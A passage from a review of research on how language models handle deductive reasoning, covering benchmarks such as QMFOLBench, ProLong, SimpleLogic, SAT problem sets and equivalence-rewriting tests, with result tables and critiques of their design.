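The other reason is that a useful signal gets weaker as the written text grows. The researchers analysed it in a simpler task, in which a one-layer network decides whether one symbol leads to another along one of B separate chains of D symbols. The written reasoning lists a whole chain, and the answer is yes if the starting symbol appears in it. The network gives all the tokens about equal weight, so in effect it averages L vectors, one per token. A repeated symbol multiplies the variance of that average by only 1 + 2/L, which becomes harder to detect as L grows. If each vector has H numbers, the network's accuracy can't exceed

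1/2 + c√H/L

for some constant c. Since L grows with depth, twice the depth requires four times the width H. A network that answers immediately needs only twice the width. Breadth has the opposite effect. As the number of chains grows, accuracy on longer distances than those in training falls in proportion to 1/B² for immediate answers but stays level with written reasoning.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis explains the small network better than the large models. Unfinished proofs don't fully explain the pigeonhole result, because only about 72% of the outputs that reached an answer were right, compared with 83.4% of immediate answers.

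The pigeonhole set may also favour immediate answers. Its 51,000 statements are only 36 problems with the brackets in different places, which doesn't change whether they are true. If the same problem appeared in both training and test, a model could have recognised it without working through it. The list problems have a simpler shortcut, because the model only needs to notice that a symbol occurs twice. A problem with a long proof therefore doesn't always take many steps to answer.

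The advantage of written proofs on "implies" problems is also smaller than it looks. True statements made up 99% of the training examples but only 14% of the test. If true and false statements count equally, accuracy is 59.1% for immediate answers and between 66.6% and 69.6% for proofs. These models learned to imitate fixed proofs, whereas reasoning models learn what to write through reinforcement learning, so reasoning models may handle long proofs better.

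### Setting depth, width and distractors separately

Results for reasoning models suggest that writing more usually helps them. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 answered 97.4% of their problems correctly with high reasoning effort and 60.3% with reasoning turned off. They designed their benchmark, QMFOLBench, so that they could vary several sources of difficulty independently.

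A program generates a chain of rules, one for each level of depth. At depth two, the chain might be "every cat is a carnivore" and "every carnivore is a hunter". The program then widens the rules by repeatedly choosing one at random and adding a condition or an alternative. After two additions, the rules might be "every cat that is an adult is a carnivore" and "every carnivore is a hunter or a scavenger". Width is the total number of additions, so here it is two.

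To write the query, the program merges all the rules into one, here "every adult cat is a hunter or a scavenger". It then moves part of the merged rule into the facts. If the facts include "nothing is a scavenger", the query "every adult cat is a hunter" is True and "some adult cat is not a hunter" is False. If the only fact given is that Fae is an adult cat, "Fae is a hunter" is Unknown.

The program next adds distractors. It either copies a rule and replaces one of its terms with a new one, or links an existing term to between one and four new terms. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a reasoning model, then turns the formulas into English about food, animals, university or mathematics.

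The same model translates the English back into logic, and the theorem prover Vampire works out the answer. If the answer differs from the intended label, the model rewrites the text. This check could miss two translation errors that cancel out. Zheng and colleagues inspected 50 problems and found no inconsistencies, but with a sample of that size, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

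Depth and width each take the values 5, 10, 15 and 20. With three labels, five distractor counts and four topics, this gives 960 combinations. Each combination has three problems, for a total of 2,880. The columns on the right show accuracy by number of distractors.

| Model | Overall | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
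| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 97.4% | 98.1% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.2% | 97.2% | 94.1% | 92.2% | 89.6% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 90.9% | 92.4% | 92.2% | 91.0% | 89.1% | 89.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0% | 85.9% | 82.1% | 79.0% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.2% | 87.7% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 71.5% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.5% | 76.7% | 69.6% | 62.0% | 58.7% | 50.4% |
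| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60.3% | 68.1% | 63.0% | 60.9% | 54.9% | 54.7% |

With 20 distractors, the top two models solved five and ten fewer problems out of 576, which could be chance. Most of the others did far worse than they had without distractors. To check whether the extra text alone was responsible, Zheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the problems without distractors plus 600 tokens of irrelevant filler, about as much text as 20 distractors add. It scored 75.7%, almost the same as without the filler and 25 points higher than with distractors. For this model at least, the difficulty was in deciding which rules mattered.

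Depth and width had little effect on the top two models, even when both were 20. Accuracy fell by 9 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 13 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking between the simplest and the most complex combination.

GPT-5.4 scored low without reasoning mainly because it got only 11.9% of False problems right and answered Unknown to nearly all the other False ones. It got 77.1% of True problems and 92.0% of Unknown ones right. Other models also tended to answer Unknown when the label was False. Zheng and colleagues think this is because models reason forward from the premises and don't try to prove the opposite of the query.

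The form of the query may matter too. In this benchmark, a True query is typically a general rule, while a False query is typically a claim that something with a particular combination of properties exists. A model could use that difference to guess the label, but the poor results on False problems suggest that the weaker models didn't.

### When a word's ordinary meaning counts as an error

Problems on all four topics have the same logical structures, so a model that used only the stated premises should do about equally well on each.

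| Model | Food | Animals | University | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 97.5% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.6% | 92.2% | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 93.5% | 95.4% | 96.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.6% | 77.8% | 84.7% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.8% | 78.9% | 79.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.9% | 64.4% | 65.4% | 60.1% |
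| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 57.5% | 59.9% | 61.3% | 62.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking had the largest gap, scoring almost 19 points lower on mathematics than on university. It failed 16.8% of the mathematics problems despite solving the problems with the same structure on all three other topics. Zheng and colleagues found that it was using mathematical knowledge that the premises didn't contain.

In their example, one premise is that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the query is that no natural number is a Mersenne number. The model reasoned that Mersenne numbers are odd because they have the form 2ⁿ − 1, while the premise makes every natural number even, so no natural number can be a Mersenne number. It answered True, but the official answer is Unknown because no premise connects the two terms.

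The fault is at least partly in the question, because the model's inference is sound under the ordinary meaning of "Mersenne number". The benchmark's instructions required terms with independent meanings to avoid such hidden connections, but "multiple of 2" and "Mersenne number" are not independent. Vampire couldn't detect the problem because it treats both terms as arbitrary symbols.

Using only the stated premises still makes sense here, because ordinary arithmetic contradicts the premise that every natural number is even, and anything follows from a contradiction. A model that brought in all its knowledge of arithmetic could prove both the query and its negation. Three of the other reasoning models scored above 93% on mathematics, so they seem to have treated the words only as labels. DeepSeek's lower score suggests that it did so less consistently, which is a different weakness from failing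 to follow a chain of inferences. Replacing "Mersenne number" with an invented word would distinguish between these two weaknesses.

### Where the strongest models begin to fail

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did not begin to fail at any depth in QMFOLBench, but a newer test with much longer problems did find limits. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, October 2026) introduced this test, ProLong. It contains 2,400 problems with depths up to 22, written in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. The names are meaningless symbols. A typical rule is that X stands in relation p to Y if Y stands in relation q to X and X has property s. Half of the queries have a proof, and the rest lack one because a necessary fact is missing.

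The researchers tested eight reasoning models without tools. Beyond depth 10, most scored close to the 50% expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.7 did well up to depth 12, then declined sharply between depths 14 and 16. GPT-5.5 remained accurate up to about depth 16 but fell to 67% at depth 20. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

ProLong's depth is the length of the longest path through the proof, whereas a depth of 20 in QMFOLBench means a chain of 20 rules. Most of ProLong's rules have several conditions, each of which needs its own proof, so the number of inferences grows much faster than the depth. The median problem length grows from 133 tokens at depth 0 to 62,000 at depth 22.

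The steep decline is compatible with a small, constant error rate per inference, because the deeper proofs contain far more than 20 inferences. A model that got 99.9% of inferences right would complete only 37% of proofs with 1,000 inferences. The decline looks too steep for a constant rate only if each level of depth counts as one step. A score of 67% at depth 20 would then imply about 95% accuracy per step after correcting for guesses, and that rate would give only 71% at depth 16, where GPT-5.5 was still doing well.

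Al-Negheimish and colleagues also separated inference depth from text length. They gave four open models a second set of problems that used the same program for queries of every depth, so the text length stayed constant.

| Depth | Tokens, separate programs | Accuracy, separate programs | Accuracy, one program of about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
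| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

With length held constant, accuracy still fell by 17 points between depths 0 and 10, so depth itself has an effect. The longer text also lowered accuracy by nearly 14 points at depth 0, where the model only has to look up a fact. Al-Negheimish and colleagues attribute this to context length, but the added text consisted of distractors, rules and facts that the shallower queries didn't need. In QMFOLBench, distractor rules lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 26 points, while about the same amount of meaningless filler barely affected it. Irrelevant rules may therefore be a better explanation than length.

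When models failed on deep problems, they increasingly answered that there was no proof. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 queries that had a proof. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the 100 queries without a proof, but its summary identified the missing fact in only 34 of those cases. In 21 others, the summary named as missing a fact that the program could prove. GPT-5.5's score therefore overstates how often it completed the search.

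The output limit, 64,000 tokens for most models, may have contributed, since the largest programs were about that long. Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens even at depth 10. The other models stopped lengthening their reasoning as the problems became deeper, which suggests that they mostly ended their reasoning early rather than running out of tokens.

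## The same logic with differently sampled facts and rules

A model can also fail on problems that stay within the length and depth of those it learned from. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed this with BERT, an older Google network that reads a whole text at once and outputs a label. The researchers trained BERT on problems drawn at random by one method and tested it on problems drawn by another. The vocabulary, sentence patterns and size limits stayed the same, so new words or longer chains could not explain the errors.

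### SimpleLogic and forward chaining

The researchers call their set of possible problems SimpleLogic. Each problem consists of facts about Alice, some rules and a question about whether she has a certain property. The properties come from a fixed list of 150 adjectives, which serve as arbitrary labels. A rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion. The answer is True if the facts and rules prove that Alice has the property and False otherwise. Problems have 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules, and inference depths from 0 to 6.

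In one printed problem, the facts are that Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the query is whether she is dull. Six of its 66 rules are:

- If lonely, then tame.
- If tender, then hypocritical.
- If lonely and hypocritical, then perfect.
- If tame, then friendly.
- If friendly, then dull.
- If lonely and plain, then inquisitive.

Forward chaining solves such problems in rounds. Each round applies every rule whose conditions are all proved and adds the conclusions to the facts. Here the first round adds "tame" and "hypocritical", the next adds "friendly" and "perfect", and the third adds "dull". The query is therefore True, with a depth of three. The last rule never applies, because nothing in this extract proves that Alice is plain. For a False query, depth measures how far a search must go before every possible proof has failed.

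### Two ways to draw a problem

More than 99.99% of all possible problems have 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so choosing uniformly among them would give little variety. Zhang and colleagues used two other sampling methods.

In rule-priority sampling, a program picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, then draws the facts and rules at random. It draws a query and computes its label by forward chaining.

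Label-priority sampling reverses the order: the program first decides at random which adjectives are True, then draws facts and rules that agree with those labels. It arranges the adjectives in layers. Each adjective above the bottom layer gets a rule whose conditions come from the layer below and have the same label as the adjective. The program then adds random rules, except any that would lead from True conditions to a False conclusion. The True adjectives in the bottom layer become the facts.

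Both methods can produce the same problem, but they differ in how often they produce each kind. Suppose the facts are B and C, and the rules are "if A and B, then D", "if B, then E" and "if B and C, then F". A rule-priority program would draw these facts and rules first, then work out that B, C, E and F are True. A label-priority program would start with those labels, then draw facts and rules that fit them.

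Zhang and colleagues state that both methods cover all of SimpleLogic, but the label-priority procedure they printed misses some problems. Suppose A and C are facts, C implies B, and the only rule for D is "if A and B, then D". A must be in the bottom layer and B above it, so no single layer contains both of D's conditions, and the procedure can't produce this problem. Training on rule-priority problems and testing on label-priority ones is therefore a cleaner experiment than the reverse.

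### Near-perfect scores that didn't transfer

The researchers drew 560,000 problems by each method, with equal numbers at every depth, and trained a separate BERT on each set. They trained another on a mixture and tested it on a slightly altered label-priority set, in which conclusions tend to have more alternative proofs. The columns show accuracy by depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
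|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 96.0% | 90.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 66.9% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 59.5% | 65.6% | 69.2% |
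| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.1% | 95.6% |
| Both | Altered label-priority | 98.1% | 97.2% | 92.5% | 80.3% | 65.8% | 55.6% | 55.2% |

Every model did well on the kind of problem it had trained on and much worse on another kind. Unlike in the *ProofWriter* depth experiments, every depth tested had also appeared in training. The correct procedure is also the same for all the problems, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT hadn't learned to reason.

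That conclusion is well supported for the deeper problems. On shallow ones, the model trained on rule-priority problems still got at least 99.3% right after the switch, so it may have learned a procedure that works for about two steps. The model trained on label-priority problems was least accurate on rule-priority problems at depth 2, and its accuracy then rose with depth, whereas errors accumulating from step to step would have made it fall.

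### Why capacity doesn't guarantee learning

BERT was large enough to learn the right procedure. Zhang and colleagues prove that a BERT model with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem that needs at most n − 2 steps. In their proof, they set the model's parameters by hand so that the model carries out forward chaining.

The bottom layer turns each rule into a list of numbers with four parts, one for each of three conditions and one for the conclusion. In each part, 63 numbers identify an adjective and another number records whether that adjective has been proved. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true.

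Each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. Its attention mechanism copies the truth value of every conclusion to the conditions that use the same adjective. The copies are imprecise, with values between 0.8 and 1 for proved adjectives and between 0 and 0.2 for the rest. The layer then adds the three condition values to get a sum s, and sets the conclusion's truth value to

10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].

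If all three conditions hold, s is at least 2.4 and the result is 1; otherwise, s is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. Standard BERT has 12 layers, and the hand-built version solved every problem of depth 10 or less.

The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce errors on its examples. Many parameter settings can produce nearly the same answers on one sample of problems, and the examples alone don't favour the setting that would also work on another sample.

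With the right data, however, a network can learn a general procedure. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train transformers, the type of network that includes BERT and today's language models, to follow chains. When the training data included enough simple examples, the networks learned to follow a chain step by step. In one experiment, they solved every test problem, including ones more complex than any in training. The task was much simpler than SimpleLogic.

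### How the number of rules predicts the answer

Zhang and colleagues argue that BERT had learned to use statistical features, such as the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more conclusions provable without making any unprovable, so the answer is more likely to be True in problems with more rules. In the rule-priority sample, the answer was True for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

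This correlation follows from logic and will appear in almost any random sample, unlike the cue that PrOntoQA's distractor removes, which was a flaw in one benchmark's design. The correlation's form varies with the sampling method, so a model that relies on it will make mistakes when the method changes.

The number of facts has a similar effect. Longer rules have the opposite effect, because a rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) describes a related cue in randomly generated sets of English sentences, where the ratio of sentences to nouns often indicates whether the sentences can all be true together.

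To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of the rule-priority sample, in which half the answers were True and half False for each number of rules up to 80. This table gives accuracy at depth 6.

| Trained on | Rule-priority | Balanced | Label-priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

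The model trained on the original sample lost 7.2 points on balanced problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole loss to the model's use of the number of rules. But the model trained on balanced problems did 2.6 points worse on them than on the original ones, so the balanced problems may be somewhat harder. Removing this one feature from training raised accuracy by almost 11 points (last column), which is better evidence of its effect. The remaining errors suggest that the model still relied on other features.

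### Why removing every feature is impractical

To balance a group of problems, the program has to discard the surplus of the more common answer. If a share p of the group is True, and p is more than half, the program must generate

1 / [2(1 − p)]

times as many problems to end up with a balanced group of the original size.

Combining features makes p more extreme. Among rule-priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are True, so balancing the labels requires about 5.5 times as many problems. If the average rule length is also between 2.65 and 2.75, 97.5% are True and the factor is 20. If there are also exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are True and the factor is 55.6. A fully balanced sample would need balanced labels for every combination of values, including those of features that nobody has identified. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible to remove all such features.

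The argument applies to random samples that the researchers filter afterwards. A test maker can instead build two nearly identical problems with different answers. Any feature that both problems share then doesn't help predict which answer is correct.

### From one training source to general models

BERT had to answer without writing any steps, and its training examples for this task came from one or two programs. Its failure doesn't necessarily extend to today's models, which write out their reasoning and learn from many sources.

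Newer systems trained on a single source can still show a similar gap. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes a system of connected language models trained on logic puzzles generated by one program. The system solved 93.2% of new puzzles from that program but 64.7% of those in ZebraLogic, an outside benchmark of the same kind of puzzle. ZebraLogic also uses different formatting and categories of things, so the sampling method may not be the main cause of the gap. *SATQuest* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on generated logic problems improved results on more complex problems but carried over less well to other question formats.

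Researchers often test general models on satisfiability (SAT) problems. Each problem is a list of clauses such as "A is true or B is false", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Clauses have two parts in 2-SAT and three in 3-SAT. These problems are closely related to deduction, because premises entail a query exactly when the premises and the query's negation can't all be true.

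Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, used this link to respond to the BERT result. They tested DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, on random formulas and found near-perfect accuracy on 2-SAT and on Horn-SAT, whose clauses include rules of the kind used in SimpleLogic. On 3-SAT, the models without reasoning training fell to about 10% on the hardest problems, where the ratio of clauses to variables gives little clue to the answer. R1 did much better on these but still made errors, often because it stopped searching too early. The results are good evidence that R1 doesn't rely on features alone, but because the formulas had at most 10 variables, they are limited evidence that it uses a procedure that works at any size.

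### Different structures with the same number of clauses

In February 2026, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, tested seven open models on 2-SAT problems whose structure they could vary while keeping the number of clauses almost constant. They used four main families:

- **Implication cycle:** a chain of implications leads from a statement to its negation and back, so no assignment works.
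- **Equivalence core:** some variables are free, and each of the others must match a free variable or be its opposite.
- **Backbone:** pairs of clauses force some variables to take fixed values. For example, "A or X" and "A or not X" force A to be true.
- **Bridge:** one group of clauses contains only positive statements and another only negative ones, with a single clause joining them.

All problems outside the implication-cycle family are satisfiable. The researchers generated ten formulas for each setting and expressed each one in six fixed wordings, such as rules about who joins which team. A model that answered "satisfiable" also had to supply an assignment, which a program checked. The table shows results for 50 clauses. In cells with two figures, the first is the share of correct answers and the second is the share of valid assignments.

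| Model | Implication cycle | Equivalence core | Backbone | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 81.7% | 98.3% / 8.3% | 100% / 76.7% | 100% / 61.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7% | 100% / 8.3% | 100% / 98.3% | 100% / 83.3% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 65.0% | 83.3% / 1.7% | 98.3% / 83.3% | 96.7% / 66.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 40.0% | 83.3% / 1.7% | 98.3% / 76.7% | 96.7% / 58.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.7% | 93.3% / 0% | 98.3% / 71.7% | 98.3% / 13.3% |

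High accuracy on satisfiable problems is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model that always answered "satisfiable" would get them all right. Llama 3.3 gave that answer to 88.3% of the contradictory problems. How often a model produces a valid assignment is more informative. GPT-OSS-120B did so for 98.3% of backbone problems but only 8.3% of equivalence problems with the same number of clauses.

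Size alone therefore doesn't predict difficulty well. This doesn't show that the models were using statistical features, though. The families require different inferences, so a model that followed a sound procedure with occasional errors could also do better on some families than on others.

Es-sebbani and colleagues also varied the structure within each family. The clearest effect was in the equivalence family, where problems became much harder as the proportion of free variables rose. In the implication cycles, making the two halves of the cycle equally long seemed to increase difficulty at 75 clauses but had no consistent effect across sizes. With only ten formulas per setting, moderate effects could easily go undetected.

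Shuffling the clauses changed accuracy in every family, although it leaves the logic the same. It made the equivalence problems easier, possibly because related clauses in a row had led models to settle on a wrong structure too early. The models also rarely benefited from repetition. Adding a copy of the same 50 clauses with new names made a problem about as hard as adding 50 different ones.

Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which isn't in the table, hit the output limit in 30.5% of its answers, and the researchers counted these as wrong. GPT-OSS-120B never hit the limit, yet its accuracy on implication cycles fell from 91.7% with 5 clauses to 40.0% with 100.

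### Nearly identical problems with opposite answers

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested models on pairs of nearly identical formulas, so the features the two shared could not reveal which one was satisfiable. They started with an unsatisfiable formula and made it satisfiable with one small edit, such as reversing one part of a clause. A model passed a pair only if it judged both formulas correctly. A model that always answered "satisfiable" would get half the formulas right but pass no pairs.

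On 3-SAT pairs with 25 variables, GPT-5 passed 79%, while models without reasoning training typically passed fewer than 20%. GPT-5 must therefore have responded to differences that can't be detected by counting clauses. At 50 variables its pass rate was 35%, but about 80% of its runs timed out, so that figure is a poor estimate of its ability. On the easier 2-SAT pairs, it did well up to 50 variables.

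A problem that is harder for a conventional solver isn't always harder for a language model. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, compared two families of unsatisfiable formulas with nearly the same ratio of clauses to variables. At the largest sizes, a solver hit about 51 times as many dead ends on one family as on the other. On smaller formulas from the same families, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 scored 20 and 17 points higher on the family that was easier for the solver, while Llama 4 scored 32 points lower on it.

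Verma also renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses in five formulas based on the pigeonhole principle. Llama 3.3 had judged all five originals correctly, but its accuracy on the altered versions was 6.7%. It may have recognised the originals because they were in the standard form of a famous problem. Llama 4 had failed on all five originals, so its results can't show whether the same drop occurs in other models. None of the three models had reasoning training.

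Some newer models do well on a task where statistical features offer less help. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* uses 200 propositional proof problems. Gemini 3.1 was nearly perfect even on the longer ones, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 were not far behind. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below 40% on the longest. A model can use the number of rules to help guess whether a proof exists, but not to work out the steps. The best results are therefore much harder to explain by the kind of shortcut BERT learned.

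## Rules rewritten in logically equivalent forms

Two statements are logically equivalent if they are true in exactly the same situations, so replacing one with the other doesn't change a problem's answer.

### One rule in several forms

The table rewrites a single rule using the most common equivalences.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | If Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore. |
| Contraposition | If Fae is not a carnivore, then Fae is not a cat. |
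| Double negation | If Fae is a cat, then it is not the case that Fae is not a carnivore. |
| Material implication | Fae is not a cat, or Fae is a carnivore. |
| De Morgan's laws | It is not the case that Fae is a cat and not a carnivore. |
| Reordering | Fae is a carnivore, or Fae is not a cat. |

De Morgan's laws turn "not (A and B)" into "not A or not B", and "not (A or B)" into "not A and not B". Researchers can also reorder the premises without changing their wording.

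A truth table checks an equivalence by listing every possible case.

| Fae is a cat | Fae is a carnivore | Original rule | Contrapositive | Converse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | True |
| True | False | False | False | True |
| False | True | True | True | False |
| False | False | True | True | True |

The original rule and its contrapositive have the same truth value in all four rows. The converse, "if Fae is a carnivore, then Fae is a cat", differs from the rule in two rows, so using it would change the problem.

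A solver that converts rules into clauses turns every form in the first table into "not a cat or a carnivore", so the rewriting doesn't make its search harder. But it can make a step-by-step proof longer. Given that Fae is a cat, applying modus ponens once to the original rule gives "Fae is a carnivore". With the contrapositive, a reasoner must first recover the original rule, or assume that Fae is not a carnivore and derive a contradiction.

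### Accuracy and family consistency

A question and its rewritten forms make up a family. Accuracy counts single questions, while family consistency is the share of families in which a model answers every form correctly. Each consistent family includes a correct answer to the hardest form, so when every family contains the same forms, consistency can't exceed accuracy on the hardest one. Jiang and Zhai prove both limits for two forms with accuracies A₀ and A₁:

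max(0, A₀ + A₁ − 1) ≤ consistency ≤ min(A₀, A₁).

If a model is 90% accurate on one form of a rule and 80% accurate on an equivalent form, its consistency, meaning how often it gets both right, must lie between 70% and 80%. Adding forms lowers consistency even if they are all equally easy, just as adding steps lowers the success rate of a proof. With 95% accuracy on each form and independent errors, consistency over five forms is only 77%.

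This compounding can exaggerate differences between models. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) tested nine models on about six rewordings each of 50 mathematical theorems. Accuracy ranged from 86% to 96%, and consistency from 50% to 82%. When they shuffled each model's right and wrong answers at random across the questions, the gap between the highest and lowest consistency scores grew from 32 points to 40. Accuracy alone can therefore explain most of the spread in consistency.

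As an alternative, the researchers measured how often a model fails at least one rewording of a theorem it got right in the original wording. On the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording, the rate ran from 4.7% for DeepSeek V3 to 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Chance explains little of Haiku's rate, because nearly all its failures recurred when the researchers sampled eight answers per question. But the measure holds only the theorem constant, so a rewording may still be harder to read than the original.

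### Five forms of 350 questions

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) introduces CRTBench, a benchmark for finding out which rewrites cause errors. It has 1,750 questions in 350 families, each with a base question and four rewrites. There are 50 families for each of seven kinds of reasoning.

In one base question, the model is told that if it is raining the ground is wet, and that it is raining, and must decide whether the ground is wet. The rewrites use the contrapositive of the rule, a double negation in the question, a passive ("Is the ground made wet?") and a negation flip ("Is the ground not wet?"). The flip reverses the correct answer, so it isn't logically equivalent to the original question. The passive is a control for rewording in general.

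The columns for rewrites show how often a model got both the base question and that rewrite right. "High" means high reasoning effort.

| Model | Base question | Whole family | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negation flip | Passive | Quantifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 98.6% | 94.3% | 83.1% |
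| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 96.9% | 94.0% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 92.3% | 99.0% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 94.6% | 98.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 98.0% | 70.0% |

De Morgan rewrites caused almost no errors. Only 60 families include a quantifier rewrite (one that changes words such as "all" and "some"), so a score in the quantifier column can be lower than the score for whole families.

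GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency was 39 points below its base accuracy because some of the rewrites were much harder for it than the base questions and because its errors compounded. Multiplying its success rates for the forms in each family predicts a consistency of about 60%, almost exactly the observed score. This is what one would expect from a model that gets roughly nine in ten rewritten questions right and spreads its errors over many families.

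The high score on passives suggests that logical rewrites, not rewording in general, caused most of GPT-5.4-mini's errors. However, the contrapositive column is loosely named. For the question of whether cats are mammals, its rewrite is "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?" This is a question about a false claim and contains no rule to contrapose.

Asking the models to think step by step changed family consistency by at most 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues explained the equivalences in the prompt, which also helped little. On their rewritten problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, while Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

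### Why more reasoning had mixed effects

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency by 25 points but left GPT-5.4's unchanged. GPT-5.4's consistency rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation and from 84% to 98% on conditional fallacies, but a fall from 92% to 20% on quantifier reasoning cancelled out these gains. Without the quantifier families, its overall consistency would have risen from 85.7% to 97.7%.

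On the 250 quantifier questions, GPT-5.4 with high effort answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times, all of them wrong according to the answer key. Gu and Chen attribute these answers to excessive caution. Sensitivity to rewriting can't be the whole explanation, because 24 of the answers were to base questions.

The answer key may also depend on existential import, the assumption that "all A are B" implies that some A exists. The SemEval competition used this assumption, but modern logic doesn't. If the quantifier questions involve steps from "all" to "some", "Cannot be determined" is a defensible answer, and a model that reasons for longer is more likely to notice that the step needs this assumption.

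### Heavier rewriting in LogiQAte

The largest drops come from Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*. Their benchmark, LogiQAte, has 1,108 questions of four types:

- **Logic (272 questions):** GPT-4o simplified problems from an existing benchmark, then rewrote them using at least four nested transformations per premise.
- **Family relations (300):** a longer description replaces one relation. "Father" becomes "grandfather's only son" at level 1 and "great-grandfather's only grandson" at level 2.
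- **Number series (284):** planet names, sums of character codes or 32-character codes replace numbers.
- **Directions (252):** the route includes detours that cancel out.

The table shows accuracy before and after rewriting, without worked examples in the prompt. Family relations are at level 2.

| Model | Logic | Family relations | Number series | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% → 56% | 52% → 45% | 77% → 60% | 64% → 44% |
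| o4-mini | 92% → 68% | 69% → 41% | 60% → 57% | 62% → 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% → 68% | 51% → 19% | 15% → 2% | 52% → 41% |
| QwQ-32B | 77% → 61% | 42% → 19% | 55% → 53% | 59% → 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82% → 69% | 49% → 21% | 28% → 6% | 29% → 17% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 74% | 57% → 27% | 24% → 4% | 29% → 14% |

Borah and colleagues report average drops of 27% for GPT-5, 21% for o4-mini and 48% for GPT-4o. These drops are relative to each model's original score, so a fall from 24% to 4% counts as 83%, not 20 points. Only the logic questions test the equivalences described above. The number-series questions require decoding, and the direction questions require more steps.

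Two students checked that the rewritten questions kept their answers, and the researchers also checked the logic questions with the theorem prover Prover9. But Prover9 checks only the formulas, and the English versions of several printed examples are wrong.

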